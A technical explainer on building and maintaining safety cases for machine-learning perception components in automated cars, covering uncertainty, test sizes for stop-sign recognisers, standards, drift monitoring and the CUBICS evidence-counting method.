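*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses the term "assurance uncertainty" for doubt about the argument in a safety case. It appears as an unknown gap between the failure rate a team estimates during development and the rate in operation. Nobody can fully describe the mix of situations on public roads, so every measured failure rate depends on assumptions about that mix.

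Suppose a wrapper assigns foggy stop signs an uncertainty of 4.7%. If the team calibrated it only with thin mist, the true error rate in dense fog might be 30%, but the car would still compute 4.7%. By contrast, a recogniser that misreads half of all snow-covered signs has a very high prediction uncertainty in snow, but if thousands of tests confirm the 50% error rate, an assessor has little reason to doubt the figure.

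### Where an argument can fail

Burton and Herd look for doubt in three parts of an argument: its context, its evidence and its inferences. One of their examples is a pedestrian recogniser with a detector for unfamiliar inputs. An assessor could ask:

| Part of the argument | Question |
|---|---|
| Context | Do unfamiliar inputs occur on these roads, and can the team define "unfamiliar"? |
| Evidence | How many did the detector catch in tests, and do those tests resemble real use? |
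| Inference | Do unfamiliar inputs cause a significant share of the dangerous errors? |

They consider all three hard to answer. Unfamiliar inputs are rare, and engineers often can't tell whether unfamiliarity or some other weakness caused an error.

They also rank doubts on a four-level scale by the economist Sheila Dow. For a claim that a recogniser misses at most 1 stop sign in 10,000, the levels could look like this:

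| Level | Source of doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | The recogniser misses some signs and not others |
| 2 | Statistical confidence | The team tested a limited number of signs |
| 3 | Validity of the evidence | The test signs may not represent German roads |
| 4 | Knowledge of how the world works | The team may not know everything that changes a sign's appearance |

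A larger test of the same kind reduces only the doubt at level 2. Reducing the doubts at levels 3 and 4 takes reasoning about where the data came from and what they leave out, so a safety case needs qualitative arguments as well as numbers.

Burton and Herd conclude that current methods can't produce a convincing argument if the environment, the task and the model are all poorly understood. In that case, an engineer can simplify one of them. For the pedestrian recogniser, they suggest requiring it to detect every obstacle, human or not, which removes the need to define what a pedestrian looks like.

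### A worked argument for stop signs

The following argument uses an invented target and a definition of a dangerous error from Kläs and colleagues. The component makes a dangerous error if it reports that there is no stop sign when there is one and does not mark this output as possibly wrong. If it marks the output, the car can fall back.

| Claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
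| Top claim: a dangerous error in at most 1 in 5,000 encounters with a stop sign | The three claims below, and a fault tree that derives the target from a tolerable collision rate | The fault tree assumes that a map catches most missed signs, but the map is out of date |
| Model fit: at most 1 in 10,000 in clear conditions | Error-free encounters with a representative sample of German stop signs | Wrong labels could hide more errors than the claim allows |
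| Input quality: at most 1 in 10,000 in each of fog, heavy rain, darkness and low sun | Error-free encounters in each condition | The team used artificial fog, and the recogniser does worse in real fog |
| Scope compliance: the car relies on the recogniser outside the tested scope in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters | Records of where cars drive, tests of the position check, expert estimates of how often signs change | Something nobody listed, such as a redesigned sign or a cracked lens, is more common than the experts estimated |

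An encounter within the tested scope is either clear or in one of the four listed conditions, so the claims for model fit and input quality together allow 1 dangerous error in 10,000. The scope claim adds another 1 in 10,000 if we cautiously count every output outside the scope as a dangerous error, for a total of 1 in 5,000.

The objection about labels is serious. Even the best of the four relabelled image collections described earlier had 0.1% wrong labels, ten times the rate that the model fit claim allows. If the team adds that 0.1% to the failure rate, as Kläs and colleagues recommend, even a perfect test result would support a claim of only about 1 failure in 900. The team needs a better source of labels, and could get one by driving past stop signs whose positions it has surveyed, so that no label depends on someone interpreting an image.

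The scope claim is no easier to support. In an example by Kläs and colleagues, 0.05% of uses fall outside the scope. Half of these occur because the car has left Germany, which a position check detects in 99% of cases. The other half have causes such as redesigned signs and go undetected. This leaves about 0.025% of uses, or 1 in 4,000, which is 2.5 times the 1 in 10,000 that the claim allows. Even a perfect position check would barely reduce this figure, because it wouldn't detect the other causes.

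Kläs and colleagues also let the probability of being outside the scope grow with time, because signs and streets change after the team collects its data. If the undetected half grows steadily from zero to 0.025% over a year, the scope claim holds for less than five months. The manufacturer would have to update the recogniser and its tests before then or find another way to detect the changes.

### What a single accuracy claim would hide

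A team could reduce the safety case to its top claim and support that claim with one large test. At 95% confidence, the test would need 14,978 independent encounters without a dangerous error.

If 2% of these encounters were foggy, the test included only about 300 in fog. Zero errors in 300 encounters is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%. The car could therefore miss 1 in 100 stop signs in fog and still meet the top claim, provided it missed none in other weather, because 2% × 1% is 1 in 5,000. A driver who commutes through a foggy valley would then face 50 times the stated risk.

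If all of the test's encounters took place within the scope, the test also provides no evidence about use outside it. In the worked argument, use outside the scope accounts for half of the permitted risk.

Separate claims also make a safety case easier to maintain. If the manufacturer installs a different camera, the team has to repeat the tests for model fit and input quality, but it can keep the records of where cars drive. If the car misses a sign because the authorities have changed its design, the team needs to review the scope claim, and adding more training images taken in fog would not help. With a single accuracy claim, the team would know only that its accuracy estimate was too high.

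### How much evidence the claims need

The binomial bound used for wrappers also gives the size of these tests. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the team needs this many independent encounters without a dangerous error:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

Each dangerous error during the test increases the number:

| Dangerous errors seen | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 |
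| 1 | About 47,400 |
| 2 | About 63,000 |

The team has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it kept driving after each error until the numbers looked good, the 95% confidence would no longer apply.

A recogniser that only just meets the target will almost always fail the error-free test. One whose true error rate is half the permitted rate, or 1 in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 encounters without an error. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A team should therefore aim for a recogniser much better than the target, or plan a longer test that tolerates a few errors.

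The worked argument includes the same claim for clear conditions and for each of four kinds of degraded input. This requires 5 × 29,956 = 149,780 encounters, ten times as many as the single claim. If the team wants 95% confidence that all five limits hold at once, it can use 99% confidence for each limit, which requires 46,050 encounters per condition and 230,250 in total.

Rare conditions are the hardest to test. A test car that meets five stop signs an hour needs about 6,000 hours to reach 29,956 encounters. If only 2% of encounters are in fog, reaching 29,956 foggy ones takes about 300,000 hours, or about a year for a hundred cars driving eight hours a day.

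A team can reduce this effort in several ways, each with a drawback:

- It can send cars where fog is forecast, but it then has to show that this fog resembles the fog elsewhere in Germany.
- It can add artificial fog to clear images. Burton and Herd note that synthetic data reduce the risk of wrong labels but require an additional argument that the images are realistic.
- It can make the car fall back whenever it detects fog. The team then has to test the fog detector instead of the recogniser, and the car loses its recogniser in fog.
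- It can set a looser limit for rare conditions. A limit of 1 in 1,000 in fog needs only 2,995 error-free encounters.

The last option would add little to the overall risk. Fog occurs in 2% of encounters, so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 in fog adds only 1 in 50,000 to the overall error rate. But the option permits ten times the risk for people who drive in fog, and whether that is acceptable is not a statistical question.

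All these numbers assume independent encounters, so 100 passes of the same stop sign do not count as 100 encounters.

### Why an RER is not a failure rate per hour

The worked argument is in terms of encounters, whereas benchmarks report an RER per image. Safety engineers may need another unit. Kläs and colleagues explain that IEC 61508 sets a target failure rate for functions that work continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a target failure probability for those that work on demand. Stopping at a stop sign is closer to an on-demand function.

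To convert an RER into failures per hour, an engineer has to know how many images the car takes of each sign, how errors in successive images depend on one another, and how the car combines them. Suppose a camera takes 100 images of each stop sign, the car meets five signs an hour, and the RER is 0.01%:

| Assumption | Risk per encounter | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted error is enough to cause a failure, and errors are independent | About 1% | 0.05, or one in 20 hours |
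| All 100 images are right or all are wrong | 0.01% | 0.0005, or one in 2,000 hours |
| The car fails only if all 100 images are wrong, and errors are independent | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The same RER is compatible with all three results. Real systems usually lie between these extremes, because errors in successive images are only partly dependent.

An ordinary RER counts harmless errors. It also gives more weight to signs that a car passes slowly, because the camera takes more images of them. A missed sign does not always lead to a collision, since the car may recognise the intersection from a map or detect an approaching vehicle. A team can avoid most of these problems by replaying complete encounters through the whole decision software and counting how often the car fails to stop.

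### Combining evidence from testing and operation

In 2021, Kläs and colleagues proposed dividing a safety case into two branches. The first is an argument that the rate of dangerous errors is below a numerical target. The second is an argument that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that no further measure would reduce it at reasonable cost.

The target can come from one of two principles. Under minimum endogenous mortality, a new technical system must not noticeably raise people's overall risk of death. Under a positive risk balance, an automated car has to cause less harm than human drivers do.

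Each branch makes up for a weakness in the other. A recogniser that misses one stop sign in 200 may be the best that engineers can reasonably build and still be too dangerous for an automated car. Conversely, a warning system that alerts the driver to some hazards can be better than no warning, so its numerical target may be very loose. Under ALARP, the manufacturer must still improve it if practicable.

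The division also determines what counts as evidence. Choosing a better network or training it longer supports the ALARP branch, but it does not prove that the failure rate is below the target. The team needs evidence from specification, testing and operation to prove that.

Kläs and colleagues argue that a team can assign a failure probability to a learned component, because the component almost certainly contains remaining faults and the team can estimate how often real inputs will trigger them. A critic might object that no software should have a failure probability, since software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. Safety standards set numerical failure targets for random hardware faults but not for software for this reason.

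Their 2022 paper puts the numerical branch into a formula. Let u be the upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures in testing, s the probability of use outside the scope, d the share of these failures that the estimator detects, and g the share of out-of-scope uses that the car detects. Then

rate of dangerous errors ≤ u × (1 − s) × (1 − d) + s × (1 − g)

Kläs and colleagues write 1 − s − d instead of (1 − s) × (1 − d), which makes practically no difference with their numbers. Their target is 0.2% at a confidence level of 99.99%. The table shows the highest test failure rate u that still meets it:

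| Included in the argument | Highest u | Highest u with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus a 0.05% chance of use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Plus an estimator that detects at least 30% of dangerous failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Plus the position check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

With testing only, a set of 100,000 stop-sign images must contain fewer than 149 failures. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, it must contain fewer than 64. These label errors lower the number of allowed failures by more than the estimator raises it.

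The 30% in the third row is a lower confidence limit. In the example, the recogniser fails on about 200 of the 100,000 images and the estimator detects 85 of these failures, or 42.5%. Because 200 failures are a small sample, Kläs and colleagues can claim only 30% at their confidence level.

A team can get a tighter limit from the same test by counting the undetected failures directly. The 115 undetected failures give an upper limit of 0.16%. Adding the remaining 0.025% from outside the scope brings the total to about 0.19%, which meets the target if the labels are perfect. Using separate limits for the 200 failures and for the detection rate gives about 0.21%, just above the target. The direct count is valid if the team fixed the estimator's threshold and chose this calculation before seeing the results.

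The published argument has no separate claim for input quality. Kläs and colleagues discuss "data quality", but here they mean whether the test data are new to the model, representative and correctly labelled. The 0.2% is therefore an average over all weather in the scope and has the same weakness as the single accuracy claim. A team that follows their structure should repeat the calculation for each input-quality condition.

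*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) continued the work on test data with tools for data scientists. Several of the researchers work for the machine manufacturer TRUMPF, so some industrial partners have taken an interest in this kind of argument.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) offers a different structure, in which a team works through a list of known AI weaknesses and demonstrates that each is absent. The list is concrete but can be incomplete. The practice classes formally avoid this problem because scope compliance includes every situation the team has not tested, but that also makes the scope claim the hardest to support in practice.

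### Uncertainty estimation as fault detection

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), Aravantinos and Schlicht criticise the common assumption that uncertainty estimates make a neural network safe. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, so no technique can by itself make a network safe.

In their view, uncertainty estimation belongs among the mechanisms that detect faults during operation, much like the diagnostic circuits that monitor hardware. It does not reduce the number of wrong outputs, but it gives the system a chance to react to them. Building such a mechanism takes three steps:

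1. List the faults that could cause a dangerous failure.
2. Design a way to detect each fault.
3. Define how the system reacts.

The list has to be much more specific than "wrong classification". For the sign recogniser, it might include "stop sign missed", "stop sign read as yield" and "speed limit of 30 read as 80". A distance estimate could have one fault for errors above 2 metres and another, with stricter safety requirements, for errors above 10 metres.

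The team then measures diagnostic coverage, the ISO 26262 term for the share of faults that a mechanism detects. It corresponds to the share of errors rejected in a benchmark, but the team calculates it separately for each dangerous fault. An estimator that rejects 84% of all errors might detect only 60% of missed stop signs.

Fault detection of this kind usually targets random hardware failures, whereas software is assumed to fail systematically. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks fall in between. If a pedestrian in an image moves by a few pixels, the network may suddenly give a different result. In practice, engineers can't predict when this will happen any better than they can predict a failure caused by tiny physical differences in a chip.

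They are more sceptical about the uncertainty values themselves, since nobody can check the value for a single image against a true value. Annotators could mark how unsure they are about an object's edges, but this would cover only aleatoric uncertainty.

Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore prefer to test the decision rather than the uncertainty value. Whether a fault occurs and whether the estimate crosses the threshold are both yes-or-no questions, so the team can count how many faults the estimator detects without deciding what an uncertainty of 5% means. The combination rule for wrappers still needs calibrated values, however.

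### Is the estimator itself an unverified component?

Most uncertainty estimators also learn from data, so an assessor can object that the safety case relies on one unverified component to catch the errors of another.

Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest testing the estimator as a fault detector, which answers much of this objection. But a good recogniser makes few errors on which to test the estimator. If the recogniser misses 10 of 10,000 stop signs and the estimator detects 8 of those misses, the lower 95% confidence limit on the estimator's coverage is only 49%. The team can use harder images to provoke more errors, but the estimator may react differently to these than to errors in normal traffic.

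A wrapper's decision tree is easier to verify than a neural network. However, the tree may depend on a neural network to detect rain, and that network would itself be hard to verify.

A team can also use the estimator in the car without counting it in the calculation. In the example by Kläs and colleagues, setting d to zero lowers the permitted test failure rate from 0.25% to 0.17%. If the recogniser meets this stricter limit, the argument no longer depends on the estimator, which provides an extra margin of safety. Kläs and colleagues treat detectors for unfamiliar inputs in the same way.

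Even with these replies, a team cannot multiply the two components' failure rates as if they were independent. Suppose a recogniser misses 1 stop sign in 1,000, and the estimator overlooked 1% of errors in a separate test. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected miss in 100,000 encounters. But if half of the misses occur in low sun, and the estimator never reacts to low sun, the true rate is about 1 in 2,000, or 50 times higher. Only a test of both components together, with enough encounters in low sun, would reveal this.

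The objection therefore defeats a safety case that relies on the reported uncertainty without verifying it. It is much weaker against one that uses representative tests of the complete component to bound the rate of undetected errors, although these tests are expensive and the scope claim still depends on expert judgement.

### Standards and guidance in 2026

In 2023, Burton and Herd saw no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned component in a safety-critical system. Standards organisations have since published more guidance, and some of it is already under revision.

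ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Burton and Herd explain that it requires each safety goal to have acceptance criteria, and these can be numbers such as accident rates. Developers following the standard also search for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour.

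These conditions correspond roughly to the practice classes. Fog that the team has tested is a known triggering condition and usually falls under input quality. An unknown condition, such as a sign design missing from the tests, falls under scope compliance. The goal of the standard is to identify as many triggering conditions as possible and keep the risk from the remaining unknown ones small.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies specifically to AI in series-production vehicles. Its table of contents has headings for deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", designing metrics and thresholds, and the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. It also lists evaluating the safety argument and reassessing it periodically during operation. A team can therefore relate all three practice classes to the specification, while DIN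 SPEC 92005 covers uncertainty itself in more detail.

A safety case written in 2026 should name the edition of ISO/PAS 8800 it follows, because terms and requirements may change. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, not a full International Standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. A proposal for the first part of an International Standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, followed in March, with definitions and concepts for a planned ISO 8800 series. In June, ISO began a project on applying the existing specification to automotive use cases.

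*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a University of York method that guides developers through building a safety case for a machine learning component, from safety requirements and data to testing and deployment. According to Kläs and colleagues, the 2021 version of AMLAS requires sufficient monitoring of wrong inputs, wrong outputs and violated assumptions, including the uncertainty of the model's outputs. It also requires developers to document and justify any shortcomings in the data, but does not explain how to include them in a failure rate.

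UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but leaves developers to choose and justify their methods. In a 2024 concept paper, the European aviation regulator EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions for which they have demonstrated the model's performance, which concerns scope compliance. EASA also asks them to quantify how well the model generalises to new data, which mainly concerns model fit.

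## Keeping the estimates valid in operation

The tests behind a safety case end before the car goes on sale. If a road authority then redesigns a sign, or the camera ages, the car continues to attach the old uncertainty to its outputs. Three kinds of change matter most:

| Change | Class affected | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept drift, such as a redesigned sign | Scope compliance | Changes to traffic regulations, conflicts with the map, errors found in audits | Fall back for that sign, then collect images, retrain and retest |
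| Ageing or damaged camera | Input quality if the team tested the defect, otherwise scope compliance | Camera monitor, declining image quality on one car | Raise the uncertainty or fall back until someone cleans or replaces the camera |
| Different mix of conditions | Input quality, or model fit if rare signs become more common | Shift in how often each condition occurs, errors found in audits | Recalibrate |

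### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. Kläs treats it as a type of scope incompliance and considers it unavoidable in the long run for any complex task that does not rely solely on stable physical laws. His example is the German sign changes of 2017 described earlier.

A camera monitor will not react to a redesigned sign if the image is sharp, and the recogniser may assign it the old meaning with high confidence. The best signal is a change in the traffic regulations. These are public, so a manufacturer that tracks them can prepare before its cars encounter the new sign.

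Kläs distinguishes passive methods, which try to detect drift, from active ones, which adapt the output by retraining the model or combining models from different periods. Automatic retraining is risky in a safety function because it replaces a tested recogniser with an untested one.

### Ageing cameras and software updates

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) lists ways a car's camera deteriorates. Its electronics age, vibration loosens its parts, and it gets scratched and dirty with use. These defects differ from car to car, so a fleet average can hide a camera in poor condition.

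In *VALISENS* (2025), a standard detection score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. The best of the project's networks for recognising camera faults had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms) of 0.98. *VALISENS* suggests responding to faults by warning the driver, requesting a cleaning or switching to a fallback.

A monitor is most useful if it reacts before the recogniser fails. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) tested a camera health score on twelve kinds of image degradation. Seven of them made an object detector fail, and in all seven the health score gave a warning first. The warning margin was smallest for motion blur. The paper measures this margin in units of severity, so the result does not show how many minutes or kilometres of warning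 a driver would have.

Software updates can change a model's input. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, 2025) tested breast cancer models on 385 patients, using measurements from the old and new versions of an ultrasound program. With the new version, one model's AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 and another's from 0.872 to 0.934, but a third's fell from 0.894 to 0.847. A team therefore can't assume that better images will improve its recogniser, and should repeat its tests after every camera update.

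### A different mix of conditions

If fog becomes more common, the average error rate rises, but the wrapper's separate values for clear and foggy images can remain valid. They become invalid when the mix of conditions within a group changes. Suppose the invented recogniser misreads 2% of signs in thin fog and 18% in dense fog. If 10% of the foggy images show dense fog, the group's error rate is 3.6%, as in the invented test set. If that share rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 6.8%, above the wrapper's limit of 4.7%.

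An estimator can lose its calibration and still rank cases well, so a team that monitors only ranking would miss the problem. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. Their ability to rank patients by risk remained stable, but their calibration deteriorated because the frequency of the injury and its relationship to the predictors changed.

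### Evidence from long use

An early study of drift in industry used 36 months of data from a test rig with 16 gas sensors. Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, trained seven kinds of model to identify six gases, using half of the data from the first ten months. All seven were well calibrated on the other half. Accuracy fell sharply for every model on the remaining 26 months of data, and calibration also got worse. Calibration worsened least for the random forest, followed by the support vector machine and the deep ensemble.

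Good calibration at release therefore did not predict good calibration later. The data combine the effects of sensor ageing and outside influences, so the study can't show which caused more harm. The study also used tiny neural networks, and the ranking may not hold for camera images.

The Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own image analysis algorithms more than 10,000 times a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on images from a new type of CT scanner. Staff reported the failures one by one, but each case looked unique, and they saw the pattern only in an annual review. The cause was the large images and thin slices that the new scanners often produced.

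The clinic stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model. In the terms used here, it narrowed the application scope until it could retrain. In two other cases, the weekly number of runs dropped to zero. In one, someone had renamed a type of scan, so the software no longer forwarded it. In the other, a change in the technical architecture had cut off the algorithm, which the clinic then retired.

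These failures were relatively easy to notice because the algorithms produced no output. Wrong but plausible outputs are harder to detect, and the clinic relies on people to report them. As a practical form of scope monitoring, the system sends an alert when it encounters a new scanner model or a value outside the range seen before.

### Shadow mode and audits

A component in shadow mode processes real inputs, but its outputs have no effect on the system. A manufacturer can use shadow mode to test a new recogniser in customers' cars before it influences how the cars drive.

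Hospitals call such tests silent trials. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month trial on 884 clinical notes. The system performed worse than in tests on older notes, and the paper attributes the drop to changes in documentation and in the mix of cases. Silent trials vary widely in method, and a review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found no clear guidelines for them.

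To count errors, the team needs to know the correct answers. For traffic signs, later images often help, because the sign gets larger as the car approaches. This does not work if dirt on the sign or the lens spoils every image.

It is harder to establish whether an intervention was necessary. If a safety monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. In shadow mode the monitor doesn't brake, so analysts can observe that outcome directly.

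Salako and Muhammad also examine logs that leave out details. Their example has 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record only the total of four failures. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The log should therefore record the type of each error, the driving conditions, the software version and the inputs needed to check the decision later.

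Once a component is in normal use, people may stop checking the outputs it accepts. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report on a random selection of the X-rays that no radiologist would otherwise read. A car maker can likewise check a random selection of accepted sign readings, because looking only at images that triggered the fallback would miss the errors the car acted on.

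Frequent calibration checks cause false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that a daily test at the usual 5% significance level will almost certainly raise an alarm within a year, even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, a team can expect about 18 false alarms in that time. The paper proposes a monitor that limits the total chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

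Suppose a team instead audits 3,000 clear images a month against the wrapper's limit of 0.30%. At that error rate, it finds nine errors a month on average. If it raises an alarm when it finds 19 or more in a month, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% a year. But if the true error rate doubles to 0.60%, the audit has only a 44% chance of detecting the change in a given month and an 82% chance within three months. A small monthly audit is therefore too slow to be the only protection.

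Some signals don't need labels, such as the average entropy of recent outputs, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) compares with its value under normal conditions. The paper checks calibration later, when labels arrive. Entropy is an ambiguous signal because it can rise in a foggy week that the wrapper already handles correctly, and it may not change when the recogniser confidently misreads a redesigned sign.

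### CUBICS: keeping a separate record for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to turn field data into estimates that a safety case can use. They divide the application scope into situations such as "foggy, dawn or dusk" and count the successes r and failures s of a component in each. They then convert the counts using subjective logic, a method of calculating with incomplete evidence:

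belief b = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief d = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty u = W / (r + s + W)

expected success rate E = b + a × u

The three shares add up to 1. The constant W determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and Herd and colleagues set it to 2. The base rate a is the success rate assumed before any evidence, usually 0.5. "Uncertainty" here means lack of evidence about the success rate, not the likelihood that an output is wrong.

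The overall success rate weights each situation by how often it occurs:

overall E = Σ (probability of the situation × E in that situation)

When the car's situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides the evidence among the possible situations by probability. If a failure occurs when the car estimates an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear weather, it adds 0.8 failures to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather.

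Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then applied CUBICS to an object detector and 10,000 labelled street images. For pedestrians, a success was a detected person and a failure was a missed one, so E estimates recall:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
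| All cases pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

A reader could not tell from the pooled recall of 0.653 that the detector did poorly in fog. With only 22 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the foggy recall runs from about 8% to 45%, so even its upper end is far below the recall in clear daytime. Herd and colleagues nevertheless use this situation as an example of recall that "appears adequate" but needs more testing. If the cases are independent, the existing data are enough to conclude that the detector is worse in fog.

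The images came from a public dataset with weather labels. CUBICS is meant for field data, but this study did not test it on any.

### Does the combined estimate show the right uncertainty?

Combining the situations gave the same expected recall as pooling all cases, but 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident.

This factor mainly reflects the number of situations, because the formula adds the constant W to each one. If a team divided the 24,650 pedestrians at random into 20 equal groups, each group would have about 1,230 cases and an uncertainty of about 0.0016, compared with 0.00008 for the pooled data. The average uncertainty would be 20 times higher, even though the groups differ only by chance.

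It also sounds larger than it is. If we convert both values into 95% ranges, the pooled recall is 65.3% ± 0.6 percentage points and the combined recall is 65.3% ± about 2.8 points. Neither range comes close to the 25% recall in fog, so an engineer has to look at the separate situations to find the problem.

The combined estimate is more useful when the mix of conditions on the road differs from that in the test. Foggy dawns and dusks made up 0.09% of the pedestrian cases. If they made up 5%, overall recall would fall to about 63%.

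The weights can also be wrong if CUBICS calculates the probability of a situation by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, because this assumes that the parts are independent. If 2% of driving takes place in fog and 10% at dawn or dusk, multiplying gives 0.2% for both together. But if half of the driving in fog takes place at dawn or dusk, the true share is 1%, five times as high.

### Sparse and misfiled evidence

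The choice of base rate matters when there are few cases. Herd and colleagues write that changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the foggy estimate by roughly 3%, but their table shows the estimate rising from 0.217 to 0.283, or nearly 7 percentage points. The 3% figure matches a change in the base rate from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9.

Even the neutral base rate of 0.5 is slightly optimistic here. The detector found 5 of 22 people, or 22.7%, and the formula raises this to 25%. With no data, it gives an expected success rate of 50%. The binomial bound is more cautious for a safety claim, with a lower 95% limit of about 9% for recall in fog.

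Assigning evidence to the wrong situation is a more serious problem. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day cases into other situations, including foggy dawn. They report that the estimated recall became too optimistic but that the uncertainty also increased, so the misassigned cases did not lead to overconfidence.

The second statement contradicts their formula. Every case added to a situation increases r + s, which lowers u. We can calculate the effect on the foggy estimate:

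| Clear-day cases misfiled as foggy dawn | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 1% (about 42 cases) | 0.030 | 0.51 |
| 10% (about 424 cases) | 0.004 | 0.63 |

When 10% of cases are misfiled, the detector seems almost as good in fog as in clear weather, and the low uncertainty makes this look well established. The uncertainty increases only in the situation that loses cases.

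Dividing the evidence between situations does not solve this. If the car assigns a 1% probability to fog at dawn on every clear day, each clear-day case adds 0.01 cases to the foggy record, and 4,242 of them produce the 1% row in the table. Small errors in a common situation can therefore easily distort the record of a rare one. A team can protect that record by counting only cases in which the situation is nearly certain, and by having a person check the images in rare situations.

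### Old evidence and drift

CUBICS assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and gives old evidence as much weight as new, so its estimates adjust slowly to drift. Suppose recall in clear daytime suddenly falls from 65% to 40%. After 500 more cases, the estimate is still 62%, and the uncertainty has decreased further.

Herd and colleagues plan to discount old evidence in future work. One way is to multiply all counts by 0.9 every month before adding new cases. The uncertainty would then rise when no new data arrive, as it should. The drawback is that this limits the size of the record. With 1,000 new cases a month, it levels off at the equivalent of 10,000. Even with no errors, 10,000 cases support only an upper limit of 0.03% on the error rate at 95% confidence, three times the 1 in 10,000 that the stop-sign argument needs. A team that discounts old evidence quickly therefore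 needs a great deal of new data to support very strict claims.

### Several detections in one image

CUBICS counts every labelled person as an independent case. The test had 24,650 people in at most 10,000 images, so many shared an image. Outcomes for people in the same image are as unlikely to be independent as outcomes for repeated images of one sign.

Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent cases as

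n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of cases per image and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 22 foggy cases came from images with about five people each, and ρ was 0.5, they would be worth only about seven independent cases. The uncertainty would then be 0.21 instead of 0.083.

Failures can also cluster over time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that causes a series of consecutive mistakes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with two numbers: the failure probability x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The probability of n successes in a row is then

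(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ) × x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

A recogniser that fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a failure if its failures are independent. If λ is 0.9, the chance is 74%, because the failures occur in a few long runs that the test can easily miss. The team would need about 30,000 encounters to bring the chance back to 5%. Salako and Zhao therefore recommend including doubts about independence in the calculation.

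### Situations nobody listed

The combined estimate covers only the situations on the list. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that, like all methods that rely on a list of scenarios, it cannot account for situations nobody anticipated. For example, a redesigned sign seen in clear weather would be added to the clear-weather record, where thousands of older cases would make errors on it hard to notice.

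Adding more situations helps only up to a point. Ten properties with three values each produce 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of pedestrians in the test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes estimating residual risk in such tests as an open question.

Adding a situation called "other" reintroduces the difficulty of estimating the wrapper's scope probability. A team should also check whether the errors within each situation share a cause, such as dark clothing at night, and split the situation if they do.

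### Responding to an outdated estimate

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists five possible responses to deteriorating performance, chosen according to the risk: review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw the system. In a car, restriction should usually come first. The manufacturer can set its cars to use a fallback in the affected situation while engineers look for the cause.

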